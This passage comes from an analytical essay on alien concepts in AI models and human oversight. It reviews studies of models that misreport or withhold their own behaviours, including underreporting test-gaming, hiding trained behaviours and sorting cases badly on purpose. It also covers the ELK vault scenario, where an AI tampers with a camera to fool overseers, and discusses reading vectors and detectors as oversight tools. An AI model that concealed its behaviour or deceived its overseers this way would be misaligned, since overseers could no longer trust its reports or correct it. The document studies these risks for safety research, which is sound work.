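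Human trait words might also be a poor fit for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a questionnaire whose traits came from how language models behave, not from human personality. The models' answers about themselves still didn't predict their behaviour on four of the five traits, and verbosity was only a partial exception. The questionnaire format may have led models to play the part of someone taking a survey.

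### Inability and unwillingness

A model may be unwilling to report a concept even when it has access to the concept, knows the words for it and has a hearer who would understand. This unwillingness doesn't depend on the concept's grade, because a model can withhold a simple statement like "I gave wrong answers on purpose" as easily as a complicated one. In principle, unwillingness also has different remedies from inability. Reducing the negative consequences of an honest answer should help a model that is unwilling to report a concept, but not one that is unable to.

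Ferrara tested one such remedy by adding parameters that remove a model's trained tendency to deny having feelings. Qwen2.5-7B then chose the non-emotional answer more often, even when nothing had been added to its activations, but it still didn't name the pain. This suggests that the trained denial hadn't been stopping it.

The evidence from trained behaviours is harder to interpret. Shenoy and colleagues also used their adapter on 56 models that had been trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to disclose them, and got at least one correct description from 50 of them. The adapter might have overcome the training against disclosure, given the models access they lacked, or both. The Qwen3 models had no training against disclosure, yet they also rarely described their behaviours without an adapter, so the 50 models may not have been able to report theirs beforehand.

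Blandfort and Pawar found signs of reluctance as well as ignorance. On questions where a high rate would look bad, models gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some models that had reported a moderate rate of gaming a test lowered their estimates almost to zero when the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points. The researchers gave models deniable ways to answer, and rephrased questions in slang with a reassurance that models do this all the time. No approach worked across models, though the slang version got informative answers from one model on one set of questions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

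If a model's activations show that a concept is prominent in the J-space while the model denies using it, lack of access probably doesn't explain the denial, though the model may have been considering the concept only in order to deny it. An unwilling model could also claim that a concept can't be put into words. Researchers could then ask it to sort new cases or produce examples, neither of which requires a description. Success would show that the model can demonstrate the concept, but failure would be ambiguous, because the model could sort the cases badly on purpose to hide the concept.

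## Which grades the worry about alien concepts needs

People who worry that AI systems will think in alien concepts fear that nobody will be able to oversee such systems. They make at least four claims: that models become harder to interpret once they pass human level, that a model's knowledge may not translate into human terms, that a model's own reports are not enough to rely on, and that people will never understand some of what machines think. Only the last claim requires concepts that no human could learn.

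### Interpretability past human level

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a chart in which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, predicted how interpretability would change as models grew stronger. Simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Concepts become clearer again as models improve further. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to last until about human level, after which models would use concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

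Hubinger cautions that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views. The chart shows interpretability falling for models beyond human level, but he gives no measurements for such models.

Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the same chart and gives three reasons to expect the fall. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and ours may reflect human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful than ours for a particular task, such as answering hard scientific questions. Or the world may be very unlike our picture of it, so a system that models it better would have less use for our concepts. Del Rivo compares such a system to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. But those people could have learned electronics with enough years of lessons, so the comparison suggests that we could learn the system's concepts too, given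 enough time.

Describable concepts are enough to make interpretability harder, because models would be replacing concepts that have names with concepts that take a paragraph to convey. Unnamed concepts would add little difficulty, since a researcher who already sorts cases the same way only has to recognise the pattern and coin a label. A steep drop in interpretability would probably require many teachable concepts.

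Hubinger thinks the fall may appear only because the chart assumes a human overseer. With an amplified overseer, meaning a person with AI assistants, interpretability might keep rising or level off. This is plausible, because a concept's grade depends on who is trying to learn it. But if the assistants understand the concept and the person merely defers to their verdict, as a car owner defers to a mechanic, then oversight depends on whether the assistants are honest.

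### Knowledge that may not translate

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the tampering.

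One remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal calculations. Ideally it becomes a direct translator, which looks up where the predictor places the diamond. But it might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People can supply reliable training answers only when they can tell what happened, and in those cases both give the same answers. When the camera fools people, the simulator gives the wrong answer.

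This failure doesn't require an alien concept. Everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be missing, and the reporter could express it in one short sentence.

Alien concepts matter when the translation is hard to find. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In an easy case, the predictor records what is at every position (x, y, z), and the reporter can find the diamond by checking each position. In a harder case, a system makes long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that have no short explanation, and they thought the language models of 2021 might already do some of their thinking this way.

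A long translation also makes an honest reporter harder to train, because penalising complicated reporters may fail to favour the direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The rules for building human concepts out of the predictor's may keep getting longer, and if they do, the direct translator eventually becomes the more complicated of the two.

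Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people enough science to follow what the vault system has learned. Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, makes many small adjustments that improve the network's predictions, while people extend their knowledge in steps they understand. We have no reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. For instance, training a network to explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training one only to predict the fold. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault system, so they couldn't use an explanation that needed ten times as much.

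That objection is about how much work it takes to find an explanation, and it leaves open whether people could understand the explanation once they had it. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the running program to everyday life might take only a few. Their claim therefore holds even if all the concepts can be described, as long as finding the descriptions takes too much work.

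A translation can also be good enough without conveying the machine's own concept. Suppose a machine knows that viruses cause flu, while people blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests come down with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the machine to answer that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever real thing makes guests fall ill together. That answer would be wrong if someone had poisoned the guests instead.

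### Reports that are not enough

Several reporters can give equally good answers in training, and some will mislead people later. Christiano and colleagues conclude that choosing between them seems to require information about how each reporter computes its answers. Del Rivo adds that a system could easily lie if it explained itself in alien concepts. Both are arguments for white-box detection, which finds a concept by reading a model's activations instead of asking the model.

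The claim that self-reports are not enough doesn't depend on any grade of inexpressibility, because models often fail to report concepts with everyday names and may conceal concepts they could report. Alien concepts would make this problem worse.

### Thought closed to people for good

Most of these sources don't go so far as to claim that some machine thought will always be beyond us. Hewitt and colleagues come closest when they predict that people won't be able to reason about adversarial examples, but nobody has shown that people would still fail after long practice with such images. The more general arguments come from philosophers' work on cognitive closure. Christiano and colleagues would accept important events being beyond human understanding, as long as the system still honestly answers ordinary questions, such as whether people are safe.

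The table gives the lowest grade that would make each claim true.

| Claim | Where it appears | Lowest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models get harder to interpret past human level | Hubinger on Olah's chart; Del Rivo | 2 | Descriptions take more work than names |
| A model's knowledge may not translate within the budget | Christiano and colleagues | 2 | The description may cost too much to find |
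| A model's own reports are not enough | Christiano and colleagues; Del Rivo | None | Models can fail to report ordinary concepts or misreport them |
| Some machine thought is closed to people for good | Philosophical arguments; Hewitt and colleagues on adversarial examples | 4 | The claim says that no teaching would work |

### When learning takes too long

Suppose an overseer has until this evening to approve a plan, and she could judge it only with a concept that takes a year to learn. If t is the time that people need to learn the concept and B is the time available, she can't use the concept in her decision whenever

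t > B.

An out-of-reach concept is the case in which t is infinite. For a decision due this evening, a year is just as bad.

Chick sexers need months of practice, for example, so a hatchery with a delivery tomorrow can't rely on trainees hired today. A half-trained sexer may still do better than chance, unlike someone studying an out-of-reach concept, but that helps only if many mistakes are acceptable.

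Easy concepts can also exceed the budget if there are enough of them. If each of the 131,000 features in Paulo and colleagues' longest lists had a perfect description that took five minutes to absorb, reading them all would take about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. An overseer wouldn't need every feature for every decision, but she would need a way to know which ones to learn.

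Over a longer period, it matters a great deal whether a concept is teachable or out of reach. People can learn a teachable concept before they need it and use it in later decisions, and a company can delay a plan until its overseers have caught up. None of this helps with a concept that no human can learn, so an organisation that mistakes a teachable concept for an out-of-reach one may give up on training that would have worked. Competition can also lead a careful company to give up on training, if rivals act on plans they don't understand while it is still teaching its staff.

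### Who sorts the examples

White-box detection seems to avoid the need to teach anyone. One common method uses a reading vector, a direction that researchers compute from contrasting examples. If μ₊ is the average activation for examples that have the concept and μ₋ the average for examples that don't, the simplest version is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

To test a new activation h, researchers calculate v · h and report the concept if the result is above a chosen threshold.

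The difficulty is that someone has to sort the examples first. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for single neurons that distinguished sentences containing a concept from sentences that didn't. This takes the same kind of data as finding a reading vector, and they settled on 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences for each concept. A language model could write all of these given only the word, because the concepts were things like "cat". Even then, some of the negative sentences may have been related to the concept, since a sentence about dogs can also mention cats.

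People can sort examples of unnamed and describable concepts with little preparation. To sort examples of a teachable concept, they have to complete the course first, and the network may be the only possible teacher. Nobody can sort examples of an out-of-reach concept without relying on the machine's answers.

Imperfect sorting may be good enough if the mistakes are random. Suppose a share ε of each pile belongs in the other. The computed vector is then, on average,

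(1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is shorter than the correct vector but points the same way. Untrained novices sorted about 60% of the chick pictures correctly, so ε would be about 0.4 and the vector about a fifth of its proper length. The variation between individual examples would be about as large as before, so researchers would need roughly 25 times as many examples to find the direction equally well.

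People's mistakes are seldom random, though. Novices who think that males have larger bumps will misjudge every picture of a male with a small bump or a female with a large one, so the vector will partly detect size. The human simulator raises the same problem. If people label a video "safe" whenever the camera fools them, a detector trained on their labels learns what looks safe to people.

Researchers can also get contrasting examples without asking anyone to sort them. Schut and colleagues got theirs from AlphaZero's search, and sparse autoencoders need no labels. Such methods could find a feature for a teachable concept or even an out-of-reach one. But someone then has to work out what the feature means, which proved difficult with AlphaZero's concepts.

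### Detectors that nobody understands

A detector might be useful even if nobody understands what it detects. Miners took canaries underground because a collapsed bird was a sign of bad air, and they didn't need to know how carbon monoxide affects the blood. Likewise, if an unexplained feature is usually active before a system causes harm, people can stop the system whenever the feature becomes active. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the vault. An overseer who learns that the video doesn't show what is really happening can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works.

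Researchers don't need the concept to build this kind of detector, because they can sort examples by outcome. The detector would also be useful even if most of its alarms were false. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector flags 99% of harmful plans and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million plans, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 100 would be right, but people could reject every flagged plan and lose just 1% of the harmless ones.

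Outcomes are a good guide only when people find out about them. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, people will record the plan as a success, and training will teach the detector to pass similar plans. Researchers can stage thefts and record what really happened, but the staged thefts would cover only the tricks people had thought of.

It is also hard to know when an unexplained detector will stop working. The feature may respond to something that accompanied harm in the training examples, such as a particular supplier's software, and the detector would then be useless with a new supplier. Only someone who understood the feature could predict this before the detector failed. An unexplained detector is therefore most useful where failures are frequent, visible and minor, whereas the worry about alien concepts mostly concerns failures that are rare or hidden.

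### The case that concepts converge

The worry would be much less serious if capable models ended up with the same concepts as people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Del Rivo associates with the researcher John Wentworth, basic features of the world lead almost any kind of mind to the same concepts. Del Rivo also considers the possibility that anything that learns a human language thereby learns its concepts.

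Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, A and B, they give both the same n items and list the k items that each network represents as most similar to item i. If these lists are N_A(i) and N_B(i), the networks' alignment is

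(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

They found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well across many tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the vision models represented as similar. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. They acknowledge that touch can convey shapes but not colours, so systems with different senses may never match completely.

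Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. If one network has 30 layers and the other has 40, that is the highest of 1,200 scores, so deeper networks get higher scores by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs usually reached. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

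Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle. In a larger collection, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. With ten neighbours per item, alignment fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on one of 15 million, which means the two lists went from sharing more than one item on average to sharing less than a tenth of an item. When the lists always contained the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed stable. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also continued to agree in large collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall.

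Researchers still disagree about how to read these results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may reflect chance correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction differ from those that didn't in both what they compare and the scale at which they work. The safest conclusion is that models of pictures and models of text agree about broad categories.

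Even complete convergence between machines wouldn't show that they were converging on human concepts. If the best models all approach the true structure of the world, and that structure is as strange as Del Rivo thinks it might be, they would all end up with concepts that people lack. Convergence would still help people in one way, because a course that taught them a concept from one model would also prepare them for the next model.

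### Human-like concepts in language models

More direct evidence comes from comparing models with people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, had language models read a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B gave the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers then used its activations to predict how similar people would judge pairs of words to be. The correlation with people's ratings reached 0.776, compared with 0.464 for a standard method that gives each word one fixed embedding. Across 67 models, the better ones also organised these concepts more similarly to one another.

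Fedzechkina and colleagues measured the similarity of two concepts by how many neurons responded to both. In the largest model they tested, Pythia 12B, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's similarity judgments, close to the 0.84 between people. The model also organised concepts in a familiar hierarchy. For example, 42% of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also responded to "animal", far more than in control comparisons.

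These results are impressive for everyday concepts, but both studies began with words people already have and looked for those concepts in the models. They could show that a model shares our concept of a dog, but they had no way to find concepts that a model has and people lack, so a model could score perfectly on every pair of words and still have thousands of other concepts.

The two studies also did not test the part of Olah's chart where concepts become alien. Pythia 12B averaged only 32% on a set of eight standard benchmarks, so it was far from surpassing people. Its agreement with human judgments was barely higher than the 0.77 of a model one-twelfth its size. This is equally compatible with concepts becoming more human-like up to some level and then staying there, and with concepts becoming less human-like in much stronger models.

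### Everyday, theoretical and specialised concepts

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the case for convergence by arguing that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and machine concepts. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar concepts, but people may be able to learn what they cannot yet do. Hewitt and colleagues describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which puts those concepts in the teachable grade at most.

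The two sides may also be thinking of different concepts. Del Rivo doubts that a system that has learned to recognise dogs or chairs as people do will become more alien as it improves, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. But improvement can change theoretical concepts. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about fundamental physics, though not their idea of a dog, and a system that surpassed human scientists would probably replace our ideas about physics too.

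Specialised concepts, such as the pawn in chess, are concepts people invent for a particular purpose. Nobody would treat a small piece of wood as a pawn without the game, so there is no reason to expect every intelligent system to come up with the idea. Del Rivo thinks an advanced system might produce many such concepts for activities that people have never thought about.

This division fits the evidence better than a general claim that concepts converge or diverge. The close matches with human judgment involve mostly everyday concepts, while AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are specialised. The boundaries aren't sharp. The concept of a virus, for example, began as theory and is now part of everyday life, which also suggests that people may be able to learn an unfamiliar theoretical concept.

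Theoretical and specialised concepts are also the ones that overseers would most need to learn. A plan for a new drug might use concepts the overseer shares, such as patient and fever, but depend on a pattern in protein chemistry that she has never studied. Tests with everyday words would show that she and the model understood each other well, but she still could not tell whether the drug was safe.
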